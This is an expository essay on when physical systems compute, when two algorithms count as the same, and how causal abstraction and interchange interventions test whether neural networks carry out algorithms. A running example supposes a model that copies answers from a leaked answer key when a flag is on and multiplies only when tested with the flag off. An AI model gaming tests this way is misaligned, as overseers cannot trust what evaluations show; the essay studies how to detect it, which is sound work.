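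Campbell and Yang object more broadly that Piccinini's account needs a theory of what gives things objective functions, and they call the assumption that we can have one "heroic". We can identify a circuit's function by appealing to what its designers wanted. This is harder for a trained network, because people choose the training objective but don't design the steps by which the network meets it.

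This condition does not distinguish the run with the flag on from the run with it off, because the function belongs to the model as a whole and is the same in both. If the model's function is to give correct answers, both runs fulfil it. If its function is to multiply, one run has gone wrong despite giving the right output, but we need some other way to find out which. Piccinini could point to the mechanism and the rule it follows, which would help.

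### What the states represent

Other philosophers hold that a system computes only if its states represent something, a view Jerry Fodor summed up as "no computation without representation". On this view, the rock computes nothing because its states stand for nothing, and the gate computes whichever operation matches what its voltages stand for. Sprevak holds a view of this kind. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir argues that because one system can implement several automata, the content of its states must determine which of them it computes.

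*Computation in Context* reports Michael Rescorla's argument that two physically identical machines can compute different numerical functions if their users belong to different linguistic communities. For example, a device that receives "5" and "3" and displays "10" has added correctly if its users write numbers in base eight, but not if they use base ten. In *Computational Implementation* (2016), however, Rescorla compares physical realisation to cause and knowledge. He treats it as a primitive concept, which we can explain without reducing it to anything else, and does not offer content as a definition of computation.

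Campbell and Yang object to one version of Shagrir's account, on which a system computes only if an agent interprets it as computing. If we want computation to explain minds, we can't define it in terms of an interpreter who already has a mind. This problem is less serious for our purpose, since we are not trying to explain minds. A larger problem here is that we don't know in advance what a network's activations represent. If we may assign them any content we like, we can choose labels as freely as Putnam does.

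If we know what the activations represent, we can easily tell the answer-key runs apart. In one run, successive activations stand for partial products such as 68 and 340. In the other, they stand for a position in the key and the entry there. It is harder to establish what the activations represent. When Lindsey and colleagues identified activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku with "Texas", an important part of their evidence was the effect of replacing that activity. In practice, people who ascribe content to a network rely on interventions, so they still need causal tests.

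### Matching information

In their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Neal Anderson and Piccinini propose the robust mapping account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the account's central condition is that a physical state that stands for a computational state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state does.

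The encyclopedia's example is a rock that warms in the morning sun, one degree at a time. If we map the first and third temperatures to 0 and the second and fourth to 1, the rock seems to implement a device that keeps reversing its own output, giving 0, 1, 0, 1. The mapping fails because the rock's physical state carries too much information. Its temperature shows whether a 1 is the first or the second, which state 1 of the abstract device does not.

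Kersten (2026), reviewing Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains how they grade mappings. A weak mapping matches states to states and transitions to lawful physical changes. A robust mapping also meets the information condition. A strong mapping is a robust one that someone can also use for a computational purpose, as with an ordinary digital computer. Anderson and Piccinini apply these grades to an argument modelled on Chalmers's and conclude that its mapping is only weak. The information condition also seems to exclude the input-list trick, because a full list of past inputs usually carries more information than the automaton's current state.

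Shagrir's gate fails this condition on both the AND and the OR reading. On the AND reading, we can infer from an output of 0 only that the inputs were not both 1. But if the output is at 1 volt, we know that both inputs were below 2.5 volts, and so both were 0. The voltage therefore carries more information than the 0 it stands for. The OR reading fails in a similar way, because an output of 7 volts counts as 1 but reveals that both inputs were 1. A reading with three values, low, middle and high, appears to pass. This fits the publisher's description at Tomlinsons, which says that *Physical Signature of Computation* shows that physical computation is determinate. The gate with only two voltages still has two readings, though they differ only in how the values are named.

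Shagrir accepts that his gate is three-valued at a deeper level, but thinks it also computes AND and OR. In reply to a similar proposal, he calls it ad hoc to tie minds only to the most detailed automaton, because a person would then no longer have a mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

The condition may be too strict for neural networks. The result 408 does not determine whether a multiplier was given 17 × 24 or 12 × 34, but a language model's last-token activations almost surely do, by Nikolaou and colleagues' proof. If we take those activations as a whole to be the state that stands for 408, the mapping fails for both the run that multiplies and the run that copies. Anderson and Piccinini allow a state to belong to part of a system, so we could look for a part that carries the product and no other information about the problem. If we found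 such parts for 68 and 340 in the flag-off run but not in the flag-on run, the condition would separate the two. Whether real networks store partial results in such parts is an empirical question, and Kersten notes that the book contains little about how its account fits the practice of cognitive science and neuroscience.

### Can we simply accept triviality?

In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Schweizer (2019) thinks that defining implementation requires none of these conditions. Suppose cognitive scientists discover the program that the human brain runs, and Putnam then shows that a bucket of water implements it too. This refutes a computational theory of mind only if running the right program is enough to have a mind, which Schweizer denies. The bucket can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, so it does nothing that the theory needs to explain. He suggests that the theory's defenders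 can therefore accept Putnam's result without giving up the theory.

He thinks some mappings are more useful than others. To explain a Coke machine, we want a mapping that takes actual coins as inputs and gives actual cans as outputs, and whose intermediate states follow the causal path from coin to can. To explain a brain, we want one that predicts both what the person does and which brain states come next. He argues that these requirements come from what we are trying to explain, not from what computation is.

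In *Computation in Context*, André Curtis-Trudel defends a similar position using a comparison from Gottlob Frege. The same pile of cards is 52 if we count cards and one if we count packs. We can invent endless other units, but this doesn't make counting trivial, because we ask how many there are of a particular unit. In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, Curtis-Trudel applies the point to Anderson and Piccinini. Their information condition may pick out useful descriptions for some purposes, but he doubts that we also need a rule that separates legitimate descriptions from illegitimate ones in all contexts.

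I find this persuasive as a reply to the argument about minds, but it matters less for comparing runs. Someone who asks how a model got 408 wants to know the causal path. In the flag-on run that path goes through the key, so Schweizer's own requirements rule out the multiplication mapping. He has moved the conditions from the definition of computation to the standards for explanation. He also sees no reason to expect only one mapping to meet them, so indeterminacy remains.

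### What remains undecided

| Added condition | Does it block triviality? | Which reading of the three-band gate does it select? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural groupings | Yes, given a standard of similarity | None |
| Simplicity | Partly, since it ranks mappings without a cut-off | Probably none, since the two thresholds are about equally simple |
| Function | For rocks, but not for the inner steps of a system that has a function | The one that its surroundings respond to, if they settle the matter |
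| Content | Yes, if we can't assign content freely | The one that fits what the voltages represent |
| Robust mapping | Yes | A three-valued gate |

Natural groupings and robust mapping are the strongest candidates for keeping computation from being trivial, provided that we also keep the requirements on counterfactuals and separate parts. But natural groupings need a standard of similarity, and robust mapping may reject networks that really do multiply. Function and content are better at choosing between readings of a simple device whose use we already know. They help less with the inside of a trained network, where we would have to discover the functions and contents first.

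None of the five criteria removes indeterminacy in every case, but comparing two runs doesn't require that. Whether the three-band gate does the same thing in two runs can depend on the threshold, but once we fix a threshold, the answer is definite and testable. We can't choose a new threshold for each run, because that would bring back the freedom that let Putnam's rock count as implementing any computation.

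## When are two algorithms the same?

Once we fix how to read a network's activations, we know which steps a run went through, but not how much two sets of steps can differ and still count as the same algorithm. Computer scientists have the same problem with ordinary programs, even though nobody disputes what steps those programs take.

Mergesort and quicksort both put a list in order. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts each side in the same way. Given 2, 4, 3, 1, mergesort sorts the halves to get 2, 4, 1, 3 and then merges them into 1, 2, 3, 4. Quicksort, if it picks the first item, gets 1, 2, 4, 3 and then sorts the 4 and the 3 to reach the same result.

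### From the same output to the same text

The coarsest standard treats two programs as the same algorithm if they compute the same function, meaning they give the same output for every input. By this standard, mergesort, quicksort and every other correct way of sorting are one algorithm, which few programmers would accept. Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats mergesort and quicksort as different algorithms for the same function, and notes that no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function.

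At the other extreme, two programs are the same only if their text is identical. Renaming a variable would then produce a new algorithm.

A standard between these two compares the programs step by step. A bisimulation pairs the states of one program with the states of another. It must pair their starting states for each input, and paired states must match in every respect we choose to observe. Whenever either program moves to a new state, the other must be able to move to a state paired with it. Two copies of quicksort with different variable names pass this test, as long as we don't observe the names.

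Whether mergesort and quicksort pass the test depends on what we observe. If we look at the order of the list after each stage, they fail, because mergesort first changes 2, 4, 3, 1 to 2, 4, 1, 3, while quicksort first changes it to 1, 2, 4, 3. If we look only at the finished list and allow each program any number of hidden steps, they pass, but the test is then equivalent to the same-function standard.

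*Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) uses a stricter definition, which requires equivalent algorithms to have the same states, starting states and vocabulary, so two algorithms that differ only in the name of a variable are not equivalent. Yanofsky defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially the same", and says that deciding which programs belong together is subjective. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) adds that each way of deciding yields a different collection of algorithms.

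### Why no single standard fits every use

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition is possible.

"When are two algorithms the same?" begins with cases where competent people disagree. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. From 9 and 5 it goes to 5 and 4, then to 4 and 1, and gives 1. Euclid used repeated subtraction, which takes more steps. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Since 9 is 1 away from 10, this version goes from 9 and 5 to 5 and 1, and gives 1. People call all three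 Euclid's algorithm, even though the third shares no intermediate pair with the usual version in this example.

One person's answer can also change with the purpose. Suppose we want to feed the output of one program into another. We can run the first program, store its whole output and pass it on, which is fast but may take a lot of memory. Or we can store none of the output and rerun the first program every time the second needs another character, which saves memory but takes much longer. Someone with a strict memory limit would call these different algorithms, but the same person with plenty of memory and time might call the difference an implementation detail.

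Even for one person with one purpose, "the same algorithm" may fail to be an equivalence relation. Such a relation must be transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, A must be the same as C. Andreas Blass sorts exam papers by dividing the pile into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion sort (putting each paper in its place among those already sorted), and merging the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds the whole pile. For a pile of fixed size, a small change in stack size hardly seems to make a new algorithm, but enough small changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

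A similar chain starts from quicksort. Programmers often stop quicksort once the groups are small and finish with one pass of insertion sort. Raising the size at which it stops, little by little, also leads to insertion sort. If sameness carried over from step to step along both chains, mergesort and quicksort would be the same algorithm.

This seems a convincing argument against finding a single standard in people's judgements. We can still choose a standard for a stated purpose and accept a sharp boundary somewhere along the chain. Blass and colleagues report Udi Boker's suggestion that two programs are the same if they have the same states and the same rule for moving between them, once everyone agrees on what counts as a single step. They reply that the versions of Euclid's algorithm fail this test even though people call them the same. That is a good objection to Boker's rule as an account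 of how people talk, but a much weaker objection to using the rule once we have decided which steps matter.

### One program, two paths

These standards compare whole programs, but in the case of the leaked answer key we want to compare two runs of one program. Under any of the standards, a program is the same algorithm as itself, yet if it contains an if-statement, two runs that take different branches may share almost no steps.

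Blass and colleagues describe a program with 63 yes-or-no tests arranged as a tree. Each run makes six of the tests, and each result determines the next test. Two runs that get different results on the first test have no other tests in common.

The answer-key model can be written as a program of this kind: if the flag is on, look up the answer, and otherwise multiply.

| Flag off | Flag on |
|---|---|
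| Read 17 × 24 | Read 17 × 24 |
| Check the flag | Check the flag |
| Work out 17 × 4 = 68 | Find the problem in the key |
| Work out 17 × 20 = 340 | Read the entry, 408 |
| Add to get 408 | |
| Give 408 | Give 408 |

Both runs are the same by program because they execute the same program. They are different by path because the steps they actually take match only at the beginning and the end. Checking whether testing covered the model's behaviour in use requires comparing paths, since tests with the flag off never run the part of the program that copies.

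Comparing paths also requires choosing a level of detail. Long multiplication checks at each digit whether there is something to carry. There is when we multiply 17 by 4, but not 12 by 4. If every branch counted, these two multiplications would follow different paths, and so would multiplications of two-digit and three-digit numbers, which need different numbers of steps. Mark Xu's date-checking system raises the same problem, since he wanted to flag a new result of the date check but not a larger addition. The program doesn't specify which branches are important, so the person comparing the runs has to decide.

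Neural networks add a further complication, because many of them have no visible branches. They perform the same list of multiplications and additions in every run on inputs of the same length. Such a network could choose between copying and multiplying by computing

answer = flag × (entry in the key) + (1 − flag) × (product),

where the flag is 1 for on and 0 for off. It works out the product and looks up the key in both runs, but with the flag on, it multiplies the product by zero. A record of the operations would show two identical paths. To find the difference, we can set the product to 500 by hand. The answer stays at 408 with the flag on and changes to 500 with the flag off. For a network, then, a path has to consist of the intermediate values that the output depends on, and not simply of everything the network computes.

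Blass and colleagues give a similar example, in which they rewrite their tree so that every run looks up the results of all 63 tests at once and finds the output in an enormous table. They consider this the same algorithm as the original if the whole computation counts as one step, but they think one can reasonably call it a different algorithm if the description also records which results the program looked up.

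### Two calculators and a minus sign

A version of this problem arises in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that agents should think of a decision as the output of a mathematical function that other people or machines may also be computing. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked on the theory, summarises it as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

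They illustrate it with an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. According to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, the agent should defect, because she can't affect her twin's choice and gains an extra $1,000 by defecting whatever the twin does. But the twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. A functional decision theorist cooperates, because whatever she concludes, her twin will conclude too.

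This argument requires the two to be running the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two calculators that both work out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one show 7336 can be fairly sure what the other will show, although neither affects the other. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares write that an agent controls what her twin's algorithm does "because those are the same algorithm". Correlation isn't enough. If a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, an agent who has the lesion can't get rid of it by deciding not to smoke. The theory therefore needs a fact about which processes run the same algorithm and which are only correlated.

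In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill denies that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not, so it shows –4 for 2 + 2. If the sign means the same in both places, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the result, so it runs a different algorithm. If the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that we can't say which algorithm either one runs until we interpret its inputs and outputs.

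He adds that accounts based on mapping physical states to computational ones usually imply that each system runs many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to match an agent's decision procedure, then imagining that procedure giving a different output would require her to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (June 2026) restates the objection and argues that without a definition of "same algorithm", the theory gives almost no recommendations.

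One commenter on MacAskill's essay replies that the theory doesn't need the word "same". The calculators are isomorphic because, for every sum, flipping the sign of one's output gives the other's. In the same way, an agent who says "two-box" and a simulation of her that says "deux boîtes" make the same choice for the purposes of the problem.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, develops this into a rule. Two functions are isomorphic if reversibly relabeling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other. An agent should act on an isomorphism only if she can find it, check it by ordinary means such as trying many inputs, and gain something by using it. The post dismisses the worry about the economy because nobody has proposed a usable isomorphism. A comment on the June 2026 essay suggests an even simpler test of whether knowing one output helps to work out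 the other.

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, replies instead that the problem is not peculiar to functional decision theory, because we also need a fact about which computation a system performs to say, for instance, whether an organism is suffering. This does not solve the problem, and he agrees that a successful account must not link the agent's choice to the economy.

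The relabelling reply works well for the calculators because one short rule converts every output, much as we can rename the two voltages of a simple gate. But relabelling needs limits. If we allow any reversible relabelling, doubling and squaring are isomorphic for positive whole numbers, because we can relabel each output 2*x* as *x*². The squaring would then happen in the relabelling, just as the test for primes had to happen in Chalmers's mapping because the machine only ever output zero.

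A coarse standard may be good enough for decision theory. An agent who can infer her twin's choice from her own doesn't need to know how the twin arrived at it, and the July 2026 post accepts that bubble sort (another sorting method) and quicksort can count as isomorphic because their outputs match. This standard is wrong for the leaked answer key because it can't distinguish multiplying from copying. The two cases support the claim by Blass and colleagues that different purposes call for different notions of sameness.

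### Comparing networks by their implementations

If it is hard to say when two algorithms are the same, we might compare networks without first identifying their algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to do this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define an interpretation as an algorithm, at a chosen level of description, that accounts for how a network does a task. If an interpretation fits a network, the network is an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

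Nobody can list every implementation, so the method uses samples. To compare networks A and B, we alter parts of A that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which gives a variant that should have the same interpretation. Then we check whether A's activations are more similar to the variant's or to B's. We do the same starting from B, and repeat the procedure many times.

Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear formula can predict each network's activations from the other's. If A and B share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be the closer match only about half the time. They call the resulting score congruity. It is 1 if similarity can't distinguish the two networks' implementations and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

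They first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal. For each method they produced 100 networks with two to six layers, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

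Networks that used the same method had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting methods and the other two. The score therefore reflected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches. Because the networks for each method varied so much in size, similar architecture is unlikely to explain the result.

They then studied two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and the Pythia models consistently use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them.

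This agrees with the earlier studies but is weaker evidence than the hand-built networks provide. The families differ in their training data and in other ways besides their circuits, and any of those differences could make activations less similar. Two of the smaller Pythia models were also unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain. The method doesn't require naming the algorithm, but it does require some knowledge of the network, because they had to know which parts the task didn't depend on to make the variants.

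Another experiment comes closer to our question because it compares two tasks within a single network. Sun and Toneva asked whether GPT-2 predicts ordinary text the same way it labels parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for tokens in general and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar. But 0.48 is higher than the average congruity between two methods of sorting a list, so it would be hard to choose one score above which two processes count as the same.

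Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate similar activations to equivalent interpretations. If two interpretations are nearly equivalent, the activations can't be very different, apart from some error terms. But when a single interpretation can be implemented in very different ways, similar activations are only weak evidence of whether two interpretations match. The method needs activations from many inputs, so it can compare how a network handles two kinds of input, such as problems with the flag on and with the flag off, but not two individual runs.

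### Why the level of description can't be dropped

Sun and Toneva's definition depends on a chosen level of description. They prove that if matching at at least one level were enough, two networks would count as using the same algorithm exactly when they had the same outputs.

The simplest part of the proof describes each network as a single step from input to output. If the networks give the same outputs, these descriptions are identical, so the networks always match on at least one level. "Gets the product somehow" describes the answer-key model this way, and Filan's objection to Xu relied on a similar description.

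Requiring a match at every level would mean that almost no two runs count as the same, because one of those levels is the full list of activations, which almost always differs between runs.

The last part of Sun and Toneva's proof shows that choosing an intermediate level, where the description includes steps such as working out 68 and 340, isn't enough to avoid these two results if we can translate between networks however we like. Suppose two networks give the same outputs, and each has at least one variable that affects nothing. That unused variable can hold any real number, and a single real number can encode a whole list of others, much as Sprevak packed three components into the number 1,500. We can therefore translate all of one network's working into the other's unused variable, and back again, without losing anything. By that standard, the two networks are relabelled versions of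 each other, even if one multiplies and the other copies. Sun and Toneva conclude that we have to restrict which translations are allowed, though a network can still have more than one interpretation when the level and the translations are left to us.

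## How does causal abstraction test whether a network carries out an algorithm?

Chalmers required a system to make the right transition from every combination of states, including combinations that never arise in an ordinary run. Causal abstraction tests that requirement experimentally by treating the network and the algorithm as two causal models, pairing their variables, making corresponding changes in both, and checking whether their results still match.

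### Translating states and interventions

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues start from a very general relation between causal models, which they call exact transformation. Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the algorithm (the high-level one). A function τ translates each complete state of the network, with a value for every activation, into a complete state of the algorithm. A second function, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention *i* that we allow on the network,

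τ(Run(L with *i*)) = Run(H with ω(*i*)).

Run gives the final value of every variable. On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both sides must give the same state. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the equation covers ordinary runs as well as altered ones.

The equation alone allows a τ that mixes all the activations together, but constructive abstraction requires each variable X in the algorithm to have its own group of network variables, Π(X), and a function π(X) that computes the value of X from that group alone. The groups can't overlap, and some activations may belong to none of them. Together, these functions give τ, and ω follows from τ because fixing the activations in X's group counts as setting X to the value they translate to. Geiger, Ibeling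 and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that every translation of this kind consists of three simplifications: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and treating several values of a group as one.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The circuit from the first section can serve as the algorithm, with B1 and B2 recording whether each pair of bits is equal, and C whether B1 and B2 are. Geiger and colleagues give a small neural network that carries it out. Its first layer has four units:

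h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others alone. If the first two bits are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. The units h3 and h4 do the same for the second pair. The next layer and the output are:

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4),

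y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4).

The sum k1 + k2 is 1 if exactly one pair is unequal and 0 otherwise, while k3 + k4 counts the unequal pairs. With no unequal pairs, y is 0. With one, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. With two, the value before ReLU is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. We read y = 0 as "yes, the pairs match" and a positive y as "no". If the weights were +0.99 instead of −0.99, two unequal pairs would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer "no".

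To align the network with the algorithm, we assign h1 and h2 to B1, which is 1 when h1 equals h2, and assign h3 and h4 to B2 in the same way. C is 1 when y is 0. We ignore the second layer, merge the first-layer units into pairs, and count (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value.

Suppose the base, the run we will alter, has the input 1, 1, 0, 1, and the source, the run we will copy a value from, has the input 1, 0, 0, 0. The last row of the table shows what happens when we copy B1 from the source into the base.

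| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with B1 from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the algorithm, B1 and B2 are now both 0, so C should change to 1. In the network, we copy h1 and h2 from the source and leave h3 and h4 unchanged. Then k1 and k2 are 0, k3 and k4 are 1, and y is 0, which means "yes". Both original runs answered "no", so we could not have predicted this answer by copying it from either run.

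One successful swap doesn't establish the alignment. The swap above would also succeed under the wrong claim that h1 alone carries B1, because h2 is 0 in both runs. But if the source is 0, 1, 0, 0, the difference between the first two bits shows up in h2, and h1 is 0 as it was in the base. Copying h1 then changes nothing, so the network still answers "no" when the algorithm predicts "yes". The correct alignment passes the test for every combination of inputs. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for each of B1 and B2, and 4,096 for replacing both from separate sources.

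We don't need to write the functions π for the intermediate variables in advance. *Causal Abstraction* describes a simpler procedure, in which we run the network on an input and label the chosen activations with the value the algorithm computes for that input. We assign these labels after the fact, as Putnam did with the rock's states, but they must also predict what happens when we move the activations into other runs. If the same activations would need two different labels, as h1 = 0 does when h1 alone is supposed to carry B1, the alignment fails immediately.

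Labelling by input also explains why researchers borrow values from real runs instead of choosing arbitrary numbers. The theory doesn't specify which interventions to try (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*), but a borrowed value has a known meaning because we know which input produced it. If we set h1 to an arbitrary number such as 37, we don't know what the value means, so we can't use the algorithm to predict the result.

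### Describing the network in new variables

Trained networks rarely have such tidy groups, because several of the algorithm's variables often share the same activations. We may therefore have to redescribe the network before grouping its variables. A translation replaces the network's original variables with new ones computed from them, and it must be one-to-one so that we can recover the originals. For example, a translation can rotate a layer's activations, as one might rotate the axes of a graph.

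H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L in a permitted class C. Geiger and colleagues propose defining implementation this way, so that a system implements an algorithm, relative to C, if and only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. The translation and the functions π make up the alignment map, which turns activations into the algorithm's variables.

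This definition requires that we can set the new variables independently, but they needn't occupy separate regions of space. Setting two of them must have the same result in either order, and if we set one variable twice, the second value must replace the first. Sprevak's radio signals can meet this condition, and so can the three exponents in his 2² × 3¹ × 5³, since we can change any exponent and keep the others. Every one-to-one translation yields variables that meet the condition, so excluding contrived mappings depends mostly on C. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions that every network implements every algorithm if C is unrestricted.

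A second circuit for the equality task shows why the choice of C matters. D1 is 1 if the first two bits are equal. D2 is computed directly from all four bits and is 1 if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The output copies D2. No variable records whether the second pair is equal, but we can work it out, because this is true exactly when D1 = D2. If we define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 = D2, we have a one-to-one translation into the original algorithm. To set B1 to 1 under this translation, we have to fix D1 at 1 and also rewrite the rule for D2 so that it compares only A3 and A4.

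With this translation in C, the second circuit implements the original algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept that result but recognise a strong intuition that the circuit solves the task differently. They attribute this intuition to the fact that we usually want an explanation to help predict behaviour on new inputs. The definition itself could separate the two circuits if it allowed only linear translations. That would exclude this one, because checking whether D1 equals D2 is not a linear operation.

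There is also no consensus on which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation, according to Lorenz and Tull (2026) in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. They add a stricter notion, in which each rule of the algorithm must correspond to its own arrangement of network components, and matching the effects of interventions on the whole model is not enough. They leave open how often typical examples meet this requirement.

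### Learning where the variables are

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to find a suitable rotation automatically, which they call distributed alignment search. They motivate it with a network that computes AND from two bits. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so that

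h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2 and h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2.

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both bits are 1. The algorithm stores the two bits in separate variables, V1 and V2, and outputs 1 if both are 1.

Suppose we align V1 with h1 and V2 with h2. On the input 0, 1, the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94. On 1, 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28. If we copy V1 from the second run into the first, the algorithm has two 1s and outputs "true". Copying h1 gives the network 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so it outputs "false".

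If we rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the two runs have the coordinates 0, 1 and 1, 1. Copying the first coordinate from the second run into the first gives 1, 1. Rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network answers "true" as predicted. The failure came from looking at individual units, each of which mixes the two bits.

For a large network, nobody knows the right angle in advance. The search works as follows:

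1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates, k, that might carry the variable. Start with any rotation.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations at the chosen layer, **b** and **s**.
3. Rotate both, replace k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the run continue.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference, and leave the network's weights and the algorithm unchanged.
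5. After many pairs of inputs, report how often the swaps have the predicted effect.

In symbols, let R be the k rows of the rotation that read off the chosen coordinates, and Rᵀ its transpose, which converts them back. The third step replaces **b** with

**b** + Rᵀ(R**s** − R**b**).

The intervention replaces the variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run and leaves everything else unchanged. When there are several variables, the method divides the rotated activations into blocks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes one block for each variable and another for activity that doesn't affect the output.

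Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the equality task, this time with random vectors as the objects. In the first layer, the best rotation gave the predicted output for 100 per cent of swaps. A search through groups of individual units reached 60 per cent, and the grouping of units closest to the learned rotation reached 73 per cent. They also tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, and the search did no better than about chance. These results are the best of three attempts, measured on the data used for the search, so they show that a good rotation exists but are less informative about how well it would work on new inputs.

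The other experiment used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence makes another true. The sentences differ in a single word, as in "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "a man is talking to someone in a car". The algorithm checks whether the first word entails the second, then reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". Here too, the best rotation predicted the result of every swap.

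The two perfect scores meant different things. Geiger and colleagues searched the coordinates they had found for the identities of the inputs. They could not recover the first object in the equality network, but in BERT they could isolate the first word so well that swapping it alone had the predicted effect up to 98 per cent of the time. BERT was storing two words from which later layers could work out the relation, and had not yet reduced them to "entails" or "doesn't entail". A perfect score for a variable therefore shows that replacing certain coordinates is equivalent to replacing the variable, but those coordinates may hold much more information than the variable does. This mapping for BERT would fail Anderson and Piccinini's information condition.

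A search this flexible needs a control, so the same paper ran it on networks that had random weights and performed at chance. The search could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

Later versions leave fewer choices to the researcher. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) doesn't need a pre-written algorithm to supply the right answers, because it reads the expected answers from the model. The researcher must still say what a variable is supposed to do, by declaring which answers it can produce and which one a swap should yield. On MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, the method performs about as well as the version that uses supplied answers.

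### Scoring an imperfect match

Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) ÷ (all swaps tried).

If the base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and the result is the network's ordinary accuracy. With different inputs, the test also checks the steps in between. It is still a little weaker than the definition of exact transformation, which compares every variable and not only the outputs.

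The score needs a baseline. In the four-bit equality task, B1 has the same value in the base and the source in half of all combinations, and copying it from one to the other then changes nothing. Copying units that have no effect on the output would therefore score 50 per cent. The score also depends on which pairs of inputs are used, so *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does arithmetic, defines abstraction relative to a stated set of input pairs.

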